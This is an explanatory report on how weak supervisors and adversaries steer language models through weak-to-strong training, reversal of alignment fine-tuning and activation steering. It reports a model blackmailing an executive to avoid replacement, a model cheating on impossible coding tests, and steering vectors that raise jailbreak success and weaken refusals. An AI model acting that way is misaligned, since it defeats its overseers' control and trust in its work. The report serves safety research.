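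### When the student overrules its teacher

The confidence term in the table had the largest effect. It replaces each weak label with a mixture:

`training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1`

Suppose the teacher gives a letter a 40% chance of being clear, and the student's own prediction rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the highest value the researchers used, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. Training then pushes the student further towards "clear", even though the teacher rated "unclear" as more likely. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, training on these mixed targets raised the median gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The rounding rule also relied on knowing roughly how many examples belong in each class, so the method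 suits sorting tasks better than letter writing.

The mixture helps people whose aim matches a distinction the student can already make. That includes the agent, since a large language model can presumably tell a long-winded letter from a plain one, whichever its user prefers. The mixture would work against him only if his labels contradicted the student's existing predictions, for instance if he marked rambling letters as clear. Even then, he could set α to zero if he controlled the training.

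In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) use small mathematical models to show three ways a student can correct its teacher's errors. Two involve regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting noise in its data. If the teacher used too small a penalty, the student can compensate with a larger one. The student's design or earlier training may also give it a penalty better suited to the task. In the third, the student learns the easy, task-specific part of a job from the teacher and keeps what it learned about the hard part in pretraining.

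None of these mechanisms guarantees an improvement. In the simplest model that Moniri and Hassani analysed, a student cannot beat a teacher whose penalty was already at or above the best value. Two of the mechanisms also depend on the task, because pretraining prepares a model better for some tasks than for others. If pretraining did not cover the hard part of a party's task, the party's labels cannot elicit it.

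### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound on the student's error. It concerns tasks where the model outputs a number, such as a clarity score, and it measures error as the average squared difference between two sets of scores. The *misfit* is the difference between what the student ends up predicting and the labels it trained on. In the cleanest case,

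`student error ≤ teacher error − misfit`

So the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it fails to copy the labels.

The proof treats each complete set of scores as a point. Let w be the teacher's labels, g the correct scores, and S the set of all scores the student could learn to give. Training picks s, the point in S closest to w. The proof assumes that g lies in S, meaning that the student can represent the correct scores, and that S is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in S stays inside S.

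1. Move a small fraction t of the way from s towards g. The new point is still in S.
2. Since s was the closest point to w, the move can't have brought it closer. Writing that out and letting t shrink to zero gives (g − s) · (s − w) ≥ 0, where the dot is the usual product of two vectors.
3. Expand the squared distance from g to w: `|g − w|² = |g − s|² + |s − w|² + 2 (g − s) · (s − w)`.
4. The last term is at least zero, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

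For example, suppose the student's representation treats two letters as equally clear, so the student has to give both the same score.

| Case | Intended scores | Labels | Student learns | Teacher error | Misfit | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's honest slips | 6, 6 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent's slips towards his own aim | 2, 2 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent's false labels, judged by the clerk's aim | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
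| Aim the student can't represent | 8, 4 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The student can correct a weak adversary's labelling errors just as it corrects an honest supervisor's. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student can represent the target function g, but they don't require g to be good or true, and they assume nothing about the teacher. If g is the behaviour an adversary intends, the theorem still holds, and a student trained on his careless labels can match that behaviour more closely than the labels do.

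The third row shows that the bound gives the clerk little protection against false labels. The student can represent "2, 2", so it copies the false labels exactly and the misfit is 0. The inequality still holds, since 16 is no more than 16 minus 0, but the student doesn't improve on the labels. In the last row, the student can't represent the aim, and after training it does worse than the labels.

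Real training meets these assumptions only in part. The set S is convex when somebody trains just the last linear layer of a network, but usually not when the whole network changes. Later work therefore writes the bound with a correction term:

`student error ≤ teacher error − (misfit − ε)`

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) dropped both convexity and the requirement that the student can represent the target. Their version averages over many possible training runs and gives ε explicitly. ε is zero if the student's predictions equal a suitable average of the predictions of all the teachers that could have led to that student. Researchers usually can't compute that average directly, but labels averaged over several teachers come closer to it, and in the paper's experiments they gave lower error than a single teacher's labels.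 The clerk could average the judgements of several colleagues, but the agent would need several helpers who share his aim and make different mistakes.

The misfit also limits how much the student can improve on its teacher. For classification, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. Training usually aims to make the misfit small, and a student with a very small misfit ends up about as good as its teacher. The same bound limits how much worse than its teacher the student can be.

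### Honest errors and false labels

Both bounds depend on the pattern of the errors, and Burns and colleagues had already tested its effect. In a simplified version of their set-up, they built two sets of labels with the same accuracy. The errors in one set were random. The errors in the other came from a teacher that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce them. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when it could reproduce the errors.

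They also fine-tuned students on labels that followed a very simple error rule, in which the longest examples were labeled wrong. The students learned those errors much faster than the errors of a real weak model. In another test, the researchers wrote the teacher's label into every prompt, so that copying it took no skill. The average gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

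Whether labeling errors are random or follow a rule distinguishes the clerk's mistakes from the agent's lies better than their motives do. If tired tenants occasionally click the wrong box, the student model can average out their errors. But if the agent gives a high rating to every letter over a page long, the student will learn that rule. When the agent trains his own model, that rule is the task he wants it to learn, so his labels contain no errors relative to his aim.

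Honest people also make systematic mistakes, such as taking formal wording for clarity, and a student can learn those as readily as a deliberate rule. In the original experiments, larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors. But Burns and colleagues warn that a model pretrained on a great deal of human writing may be much better at predicting people's errors than their students were at predicting a small model's. Strong models might therefore learn honest human mistakes more often than these results suggest.

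This literature seems to have no experiments with a deliberately hostile weak supervisor. The closest is one of the artificial label sets by Burns and colleagues, who flipped the labels that the ceiling model got right most confidently. They describe this as adversarial bias, but it was a stress test of the student, with no second party pursuing its own aim.

A supervisor who suspects bad labels has some options. When Burns and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on a student's final activations, using correct labels, it averaged 72% accuracy. When they first fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then trained the same kind of classifier, accuracy rose to 78%, against 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to extract from the model. After fine-tuning on weak labels, the clerk could train such a classifier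 on the caseworker's 500 marks, or she could use the marks to check a suspicious batch before training. She could also use a critic model to improve the labels.

### When the supervision is biased

Systematic bias often comes unintentionally from the choice of examples. If nearly all the clear letters in the caseworker's pile were rent reminders, the small model might treat any mention of rent as a sign of clarity. Machine-learning researchers call this a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

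Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied such bias in image models. A familiar example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pasture and most camels in desert. The images that break this pattern are the minority group. Results depended on the minority's share of both the correctly labelled data that trained the teacher and the unlabelled data that the teacher then labelled for the student.

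In their mathematical model, the student always beats its teacher if the two shares are equal and there are enough unlabelled examples. If the shares differ, the student may do worse than its teacher however many examples there are. When the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the errors due to bias are proportional to

`teacher: (test share − teacher's share)²`
`student: (unlabelled share − teacher's share)²`

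In a balanced test, the minority share is 50%. If the share was 40% in the teacher's data and is 10% in the unlabelled data, the teacher's bias term is 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. The student still has less error from noise, but if the two groups look different enough, the ninefold increase in bias outweighs that reduction.

Experiments on four image datasets fitted the theory. With an unbiased teacher, a larger minority share in the unlabelled data helped the student. With a biased teacher, the student gained on all four datasets when the unlabelled data was just as skewed, and gained less as that data became more balanced. This is surprising because more representative data usually helps. The likely reason is that the teacher gets minority cases wrong, and more balanced data contains more of these errors for the student to copy.

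These gains are measured relative to the teacher. A student can beat a badly biased teacher and still be biased, so a positive gain doesn't mean that the student has learned what the teacher intended.

Liu, Dong and Lei also tested a fix. After the usual training, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that puts less weight on labels to which the student assigns low probability. Accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, and average relative improvements ranged from about 4% to 12% across the datasets. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the minority examples, but it relies on the student's confidence, and a student that has learned a simple false rule may be very confident.

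If the clerk runs the training, she has one advantage because she can choose which drafts the teacher marks and match them to the caseworker's pile. An outsider who could influence that choice might weaken her results without changing any labels, though the study didn't test this.

### Two aims in the same training run

So far each student has had one set of labels, but developers usually train for several aims that can conflict. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined where a student sacrifices one aim for another. Their models are now old, ranging from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B and Llama 3.

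The weak teacher supplied 4,000 labels that favoured harmless replies. In one version, the researchers also rewarded the student whenever it leaned towards the harmful reply, to stand in for another supervisor with the opposite preference. In a more realistic version, they added 4,000 examples that favoured helpful replies. They then looked at test cases that the student got right when trained only for harmlessness but got wrong when trained for both aims.

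Their *deception score* is the share of those lost cases that lie in the teacher's blind spot, where the strong model can answer confidently and the weak one can't. If a second aim spoils 100 answers and 30 of them are in the blind spot, the score is 0.3. The clerk could not notice those 30 from her own knowledge.

On the reward-modelling task, scores were around 0.2 or higher in both versions, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest teacher. Scores rose as the capability gap widened. Using only the teacher's correct, high-confidence labels didn't help. Putting a medium-sized model between teacher and student lowered the scores, but not enough to remove the problem.

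"Deception" is a strong word for this score, which records where errors fall but can't show that they were deliberate. A stronger student also has a larger region of knowledge that its teacher lacks, so more errors would fall there by chance. If that region held 30% of all test cases, a score of 0.3 would be expected by chance. Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the region, which suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation. They also found a similar pattern without any conflicting aim, but they concede that the teacher's wrong labels could explain it.

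Even on the cautious reading, this is bad for a weak supervisor, because someone who introduces a competing aim can do some damage in the areas the clerk overlooks without knowing what they are. He does need a lot of influence over the training. In the experiment with helpful examples, the second aim had as many examples as the first, far more than 40 false ratings among thousands. The study also used only harmlessness as the main aim. An adversary who fine-tunes a model against its earlier training might get unreliable results in his own blind spots, but the study didn't measure this.

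### Returning towards pretrained behaviour

The clearest candidate for an asymmetry between supervisors and adversaries is that undoing a model's alignment may be easier than aligning it. The supervisor has to train the model away from the behaviour it acquired in pretraining, whereas the adversary trains it back towards that behaviour.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency *elasticity* and divide it into two parts. *Resistance* means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. *Rebound* means that the further training has moved a model from that behaviour, the faster the model returns when later training pushes it back.

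To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They had every copy answer a set of prompts that were not used in the fine-tuning. Then they trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, which continues the alignment, and later copies on earlier copies' answers, which reverses it. They did this for three Llama models and three datasets, which covered following instructions, truthfulness and safety.

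The reverse direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202 for one model on the instruction data, and others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Lower loss doesn't necessarily mean an easier return, because the two directions train on different text and the earlier copies' answers may have been more predictable.

One test of rebound used film reviews. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive reviews, then trained the resulting models on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training wrote more positive reviews at first, but after a small amount of negative training, their positivity fell faster and ended up lower than that of models with less positive training. The fall then levelled off. The researchers found the same pattern with safety training. In a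 comparison of Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the pattern was stronger in the larger models. It was also stronger in models with more pretraining data.

Their explanation rests on the sizes of the datasets. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, so they used compression to measure how closely a model fits each dataset. They derived that when new training disturbs a model, the change in fit is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

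`size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same for every dataset`

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model loses about 1,000 times as much of its fit to the alignment data as of its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. Their derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, although in practice pretraining comes first. It also assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, and they name this second assumption as the main weakness of the theory.

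Later work has mostly refined the idea. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the framework from whole datasets to individual training examples. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B models whose behaviour had returned to the baseline still carried traces of the earlier fine-tuning, and that those with more of it were quicker to align again. A pull towards pretraining does not fully explain these results.

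How much elasticity helps an adversary depends on what he wants. Elasticity pulls the model back towards whatever was common in its pretraining text, which may be harmful or harmless. If the pretrained model wrote long, formal letters by default, someone who undoes the clerk's training gets such letters with little effort. But the agent wants letters with the deadline in the fourth paragraph. Undoing the clerk's training doesn't give him that, so he still has to train the model to do it, and he meets the same resistance she did. The film-review test can't show how the two effects compare, because it always put the positive training first.

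The asymmetry matters most for safety training, since a pretrained model has not learned to refuse and a return to its earlier behaviour can be enough for someone who wants it to comply. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, try to build safety into pretraining itself so that later fine-tuning undoes less of it. The traces that survive a reversal also give some help to whoever holds the model. If the housing office finds that its own copy has drifted, it may be able to restore the plain style with less training than the first time, though it can't do that for a copy the agent has downloaded.

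## Steering through a model's internal activations

In *activation steering*, a program adds a vector to a model's activations at one or more layers while the model runs. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't change the model's weights. The program can also subtract the vector, which pushes the model in the opposite direction and takes no extra computation. In principle, then, the method should help weak supervisors and weak adversaries equally.

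### Making a vector from two piles of letters

A *steering vector* comes from two sets of examples, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't. The program runs both sets through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and subtracts one average from the other:

`v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)`

Here h is an activation and v is the steering vector. To apply it, the program replaces each activation at that layer with

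`h′ = h + αv`

The number α sets the strength. A positive α adds the trait and a negative α takes it away.

None of this requires training or many examples. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) follow a common recipe that uses five pairs of standing instructions, with one instruction in each pair bringing out the trait and the other suppressing it. Combining all ten with 20 questions gives 200 responses, which are enough for one vector.

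Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the clerk has two plain letters with activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two long-winded ones with activations (0, 2) and (2, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives her vector for plainness, (3, −1). Partway through a new letter, the model has an activation of (1, 2) and must choose between "use" and "utilise". Suppose the remaining layers make the logit of "use" minus the logit of "utilise" equal to the activation's first number minus 2.

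| α | New activation | Logit gap | "use" | "utilise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| +1 | (4, 1) | +2 | 88% | 12% |
| −1 | (−2, 3) | −4 | 2% | 98% |

The clerk sets α to +1 and the agent sets it to −1. If the agent had made his own vector from the same four letters with the two piles swapped, he would have got (−3, 1), which is the clerk's vector with the sign reversed. The sign depends only on which pile is called the trait.

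She built her vector by comparing plain letters with long-winded ones, so reversing it steers the model towards long-windedness. Like the reversed proxy-tuning offset, the reversed vector won't move the deadline unless her long-winded letters happened to bury it.

### The price of a stronger push

In the toy model, steering moves the logit gap by exactly 3 in either direction. In a real model, many layers lie between the steered activation and the logits, and they can respond quite differently to a large push than to a small one.

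Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived the effects of steering under simplifying assumptions. They score each answer +1 if it shows the wanted behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. They assume that steering moves the final activation in a direction that separates the two kinds of answer, and that this direction is random with respect to right and wrong answers on unrelated questions. At moderate steering strengths, the average behaviour score then rises roughly linearly with strength, while the chance of answering an unrelated question correctly falls quadratically.

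The damage grows with the square of the steering strength because small random pushes mostly cancel out. Suppose two wrong answers start with a weight of 1 each, and steering raises the logit of one by r and lowers the other by r. Their combined weight changes from 2 to e^r + e^(−r), which is about 2 + r² when r is small. The total is 2.01 at r = 0.1 and 2.04 at r = 0.2, so doubling the push quadruples the damage. At r = 2 the total is 7.5, and the right answer has lost much of its share.

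The theorem applies whether the behaviour is desirable or undesirable. Wolf and colleagues tested both kinds on models of that period and found the predicted pattern in each.

Newer experiments show that steering a model towards a trait can damage its text more than steering away from it. Izawa and colleagues steered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters towards and away from six personas, and had a language model score each response for coherence. Strong enough steering in either direction damaged the text, but for all six personas in both models, coherence collapsed at a lower strength and more steeply when they amplified the persona than when they suppressed it. They attribute the difference to amplification moving the model further from its ordinary output, whereas suppressing an extreme persona moves it back towards normal text.

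This favours whoever wants the more ordinary result, which will often be the supervisor if the model was trained to be a polite, sensible assistant. But the six personas included humorous and passionate ones as well as an evil one, so the penalty falls on unusual aims, even harmless ones. It doesn't fall on an ordinary aim such as writing a long-winded business letter.

A supervisor who relies on common tests can miss the damage from steering. For nearly all the personas, scores on a broad knowledge test changed by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent.

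Izawa and colleagues also traced most of the persona effect in each model to three attention heads, components that carry information between token positions. Steering only those heads produced the personas with much less loss of coherence. This makes unusual styles easier to reach, so it probably also narrows the gap between the two directions.

Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments in which the company steered its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with emotion vectors. In one set, an early version of the model played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Moderate steering with the "anger" vector made blackmail more frequent. Strong steering led the model to reveal the executive's secret to the whole company, which destroyed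 its leverage.

In another set of experiments, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. Adding the "calm" vector reduced cheating and subtracting it increased cheating, as expected from the formula. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating by about as much as subtracting "calm" did. But subtracting "calm" filled the text with outbursts in capital letters, while adding "desperate" sometimes left the reasoning composed and methodical. A supervisor reading the model's output would have noticed the subtraction of "calm" much sooner than the addition of "desperate".

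### Which behaviours steering moves

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They made a vector for each behaviour from 200 examples, applied it at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly the responses showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. They also prompted the same model to show each behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
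|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception or flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth type, style and formatting, were mixed. Steering reliably produced double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

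The largest gains over prompting were for hallucination (making things up), power-seeking and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points, but it lowered the scores for playing Marie Curie and a doctor by 40 to 60 points. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play Marie Curie convincingly. Proxy tuning similarly changed style more easily than substance.

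The researchers call the results for misaligned behaviour alarming, and the individual gains are large. On average, though, misaligned behaviours scored only about 2 points higher with steering than with prompting, and well below personality traits. The ranking changed in a separate experiment that varied the steering strength, where personas and style cues peaked higher than personality traits and misaligned behaviours. The study therefore gives good evidence that steering can bring out some bad traits, but weak evidence that bad traits are easier to steer than harmless ones. It also used only one model, one layer and one AI judge.

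Steering badly damaged relevance and coherence in these tests. The average score for relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. As the steering strength increased, the trait grew stronger up to a point, then faded as the text broke down. This damage is a problem for both the clerk, who wants a plain letter, and the agent, who wants a rambling one, because both need the letter to stay on topic.

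### Judging a vector before using it

It would help to know which vectors will work before using them. Bas and Novak tested one obvious predictor, how much the activations differ between the two sets of examples. Across their 50 behaviours, they found no relationship between this difference and the success of steering. The correlation was −0.045, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

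Later work found a measure that does predict success. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divide the squared length of the vector by the amount of scatter within the two piles:

`signal-to-noise ratio = |v|² / (variance within pile 1 + variance within pile 2)`

In the clerk's example, |v|² is 3² + 1² = 10 and each pile has a variance of 1, so the ratio is 5. If the letters in each pile were three times as scattered around the same averages, each variance would be 9 and the ratio would fall to about 0.6. The vector would be the same, so a measure based only on its length would not change.

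Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's answers. The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because Bas and Novak judged free-form text and didn't scale the gap by the scatter, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured logits on multiple-choice questions.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) reached a compatible result on 36 two-choice datasets, where steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. Braun also notes that a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. These failures matter most to someone who sends letters out without reading them.

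Another check is to measure how directly the model's output step can read a concept from the activations. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), this measure's correlation with the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. In the middle layer of one small model, the activations contained factual concepts in a form the output step could not use, and steering had no effect. Measurements on a model with 1.5 billion parameters also predicted which concepts would steer well in models with 7 and 8 billion, so a party with little money can screen concepts on a cheap model.

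Like the vectors, these checks don't favor one target over another. Swapping the two piles leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, so plain and long-winded writing get the same score, and the score doesn't show that steering in one direction damages the text sooner. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their measure could also help malicious users find traits that are easy to steer.

### Side effects on refusals

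Steering with a vector for one trait can also change another. In the clerk's example, suppose a higher second number in an activation means the model is more likely to refuse a request. Her plain letters happened to have lower values there than her long-winded ones, so her vector is (3, −1), and adding it makes the model slightly less likely to refuse. When the agent subtracts the vector, the model becomes slightly more likely to refuse. The clerk therefore weakens a safeguard and the agent strengthens it, though both meant only to change the style.

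The usual measure of this overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If the refusal direction is (0, 1), its cosine similarity with her vector is −1/√10, or about −0.32.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits not explicitly tied to refusal in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of attempts to get around the models' safeguards by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. A trait's meaning predicted this effect poorly. Its vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better, and in one set of tests it explained at least 85% of the variation in every model except the smallest.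 Among the Qwen models, the larger ones were more sensitive to this overlap.

A steering vector that weakens refusals as a side effect hurts a supervisor more than an adversary. A supervisor who wanted plain letters gets a less safe model and may not know it, while an adversary who didn't care about refusals loses nothing. If the vector happens to strengthen refusals, honest users face more unnecessary ones.

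The obvious repair is to remove the overlapping part. Taking the refusal component out of (3, −1) leaves (3, 0), which makes letters just as plain and doesn't change the second number. In real models, Li and colleagues found that this reduced the side effects by only about 15% to 25% on average in all but the smallest model. They suggest two reasons: refusal probably depends on several directions instead of one, and later layers may recreate the part the program removed.

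Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, had much more success by searching for the harmful part of each vector instead of assuming where it lay. Their optimisation procedure looks for the direction whose removal best restores the model's refusals of harmful requests. The steered output must also stay close to what the original vector produced, and the model mustn't refuse more harmless requests than it does without steering. If a candidate violates either condition, the procedure automatically gives that condition more weight.

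The researchers tested the method on three models and three traits. The table gives the average success rate of attempts to bypass the safeguards, so lower is better. The last column compares the change in the intended trait after the repair with the change from the original vector.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Steering effect after repair |
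|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

On both Qwen models, the repaired vectors left the safeguards stronger than they were without steering. The main loss was on Qwen2.5-14B, where the repaired vectors kept only about 75% of the effect when the researchers steered towards a trait. Refusals of ordinary requests hardly changed. On the Llama model, the repaired vectors raised refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous by up to about 4 percentage points compared with the original vectors.

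Both conditions were necessary. In one test without them, the procedure raised false refusals by 50 percentage points and moved the trait in the wrong direction. Li and Kasneci therefore describe the harmful part of a vector as separable from the useful part but tightly entangled with it.

The repair lets a careful supervisor avoid an accident, but an adversary with his own copy of the model can still use the original vector.

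### Steering a model back

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses activation steering to keep models close to the behaviour their developers intended. The researchers recorded three open-weight models' activations while the models played up to 275 roles, and again while they behaved as usual. The difference between the usual average and the role-playing average gave a direction called the Assistant Axis. Steering towards the usual behaviour greatly reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked a model to adopt a harmful persona, while steering away from it increased them only slightly. However, even without steering, the models gave harmful answers to these prompts most of the time, which left less room for an increase than for a reduction.

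Adding a vector at every token changes the activations even when the model is behaving well. *Activation capping* avoids this by setting a minimum. If v is a vector of length 1 along the axis and τ is the minimum, the rule is

`h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)`

The dot product h · v measures how far the activation lies along the axis. Suppose v is (1, 0) and the clerk sets a minimum plainness of 3. An activation of (1, 2) has a plainness of 1, which is 2 below the minimum, so the program adds 2v and gets (3, 2). An activation of (4, 1) is above the minimum, so the program leaves it unchanged.

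Lu and colleagues applied their cap at 8 layers of one model and 16 of another. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the cap's threshold needs careful calibration. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English don't transfer to other languages, so a housing office that writes to tenants in several languages couldn't rely on a single threshold.

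Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested whether steering can restore honesty and compassion when someone has tampered with a model's instructions. They gave models standing instructions to deceive users or dismiss their distress, then steered the models' activations toward honesty or compassion. They made each steering vector from only 50 scenarios, each with a good and a bad response.

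Steering every token by the same amount restored much of the wanted behaviour, but it made the models worse at general tasks and more repetitive in long conversations. The researchers therefore tried two selective methods, which change a token's activation only if it falls on the wrong side of a boundary between good and bad examples. One method moves the activation to a fixed target on the good side. The other reflects it across the boundary, so activations farther from the boundary move more. Both restored about as much of the behaviour as uniform steering, with less repetition. The reflecting method preserved general abilities best, while the fixed-target method still reduced them when steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty.

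The same honesty vector also worked outside the situation it came from. Herbster and colleagues used a vector made from the original model to steer a version that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The model's score on an honesty test had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2% after the fine-tuning. Steering raised it to 79.4% with the fixed target and 74.6% with reflection. In another test, an investigator had to discover behaviours that a developer had trained a model to hide. The investigator succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time with selective steering, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool.

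On these results, the housing office has an advantage over an agent who can reach its model only through text. If he slips misleading instructions into a document that the model reads, the office can correct the resulting activations. It doesn't have to recognise the trick first, because the selective methods respond to where the activations end up, whatever moved them there. Herbster and colleagues tested corrupted standing instructions rather than instructions planted in documents, so applying their results here is an extrapolation.

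### Who can reach the activations

Once someone has access to a model's activations, steering it takes little data or compute. Bas and Novak found that about 10 examples were enough to find a vector's direction, while 100 or more reduced the noise and allowed stronger steering. Adding one vector at one layer takes almost no computation beyond running the large model, so steering needs less compute than proxy tuning.

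Only the developer of a closed model can steer its activations, unless it offers steering as a service, in which case it still decides which vectors to allow. Honest customers often don't need steering, because a prompt works as well or better, as it did for the personas and public figures in Bas and Novak's tests.

But a prompt has to state or imply what its author wants, and a model can be trained to refuse on that basis. Steering with a vector requires no request, so an agent who subtracts the clerk's plainness vector never has to tell the model that he hopes his tenants will miss the deadline. Access to activations is therefore more valuable to someone whose aims the model would refuse to help with than to someone who could just ask.

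Large models show a slight resistance to steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards irrelevant subjects, such as cooking terms when the question was about organising closets. In 3.8% of its responses, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself, started again and gave a better answer while the steering continued. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track when it went off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

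McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish hostile steering from helpful steering, so the same resistance could interfere with a supervisor's corrections. The resistance also arose when the text had gone off topic. A letter that stays on topic but is too long and doesn't give the deadline until the fourth paragraph would probably not trigger it.

If an adversary can download the weights, he can make his own steering vectors or reverse the supervisor's. He can also leave out an activation cap, just as he could leave out a decoding filter.

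## Debate and critique with a weak judge

Debate and critique work through text, so anyone who can chat with a strong model can try them without access to its probabilities or activations. They are meant for questions a weak supervisor can't answer alone. The clerk can see that one draft is shorter, but she may not know which one tenants will understand better. A strong model may give the right answer, and these methods are supposed to help her decide whether to believe it.

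### Who argues and who decides

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. It has five steps:

1. Two copies of a strong model receive a question, such as which of two drafts tenants are less likely to misread.
2. Each copy states an answer. They are allowed to agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, and each can respond to what the other has written.
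4. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. It changes the debaters but not the judge.

Researchers compare debate with simpler procedures.

| Procedure | Who argues | What the weak party does | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two strong models, usually for opposite answers | Reads both sides and picks one | Winning the verdict |
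| Consultancy | One strong model, for one answer | May ask questions, then accepts or rejects the answer | Acceptance |
| Critique before a judge | One strong model proposes an answer and another criticises it | Reads both and rules on the answer | Acceptance for the proposer, often rejection for the critic |
| Critique by a weak model | Nobody; the strong model revises its own answer | Comments on the first attempt | Revisions that turn out well, if there is any training |

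*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary chatbot use resembles consultancy because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In consultancy experiments, researchers often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

### Why the truth might have an advantage

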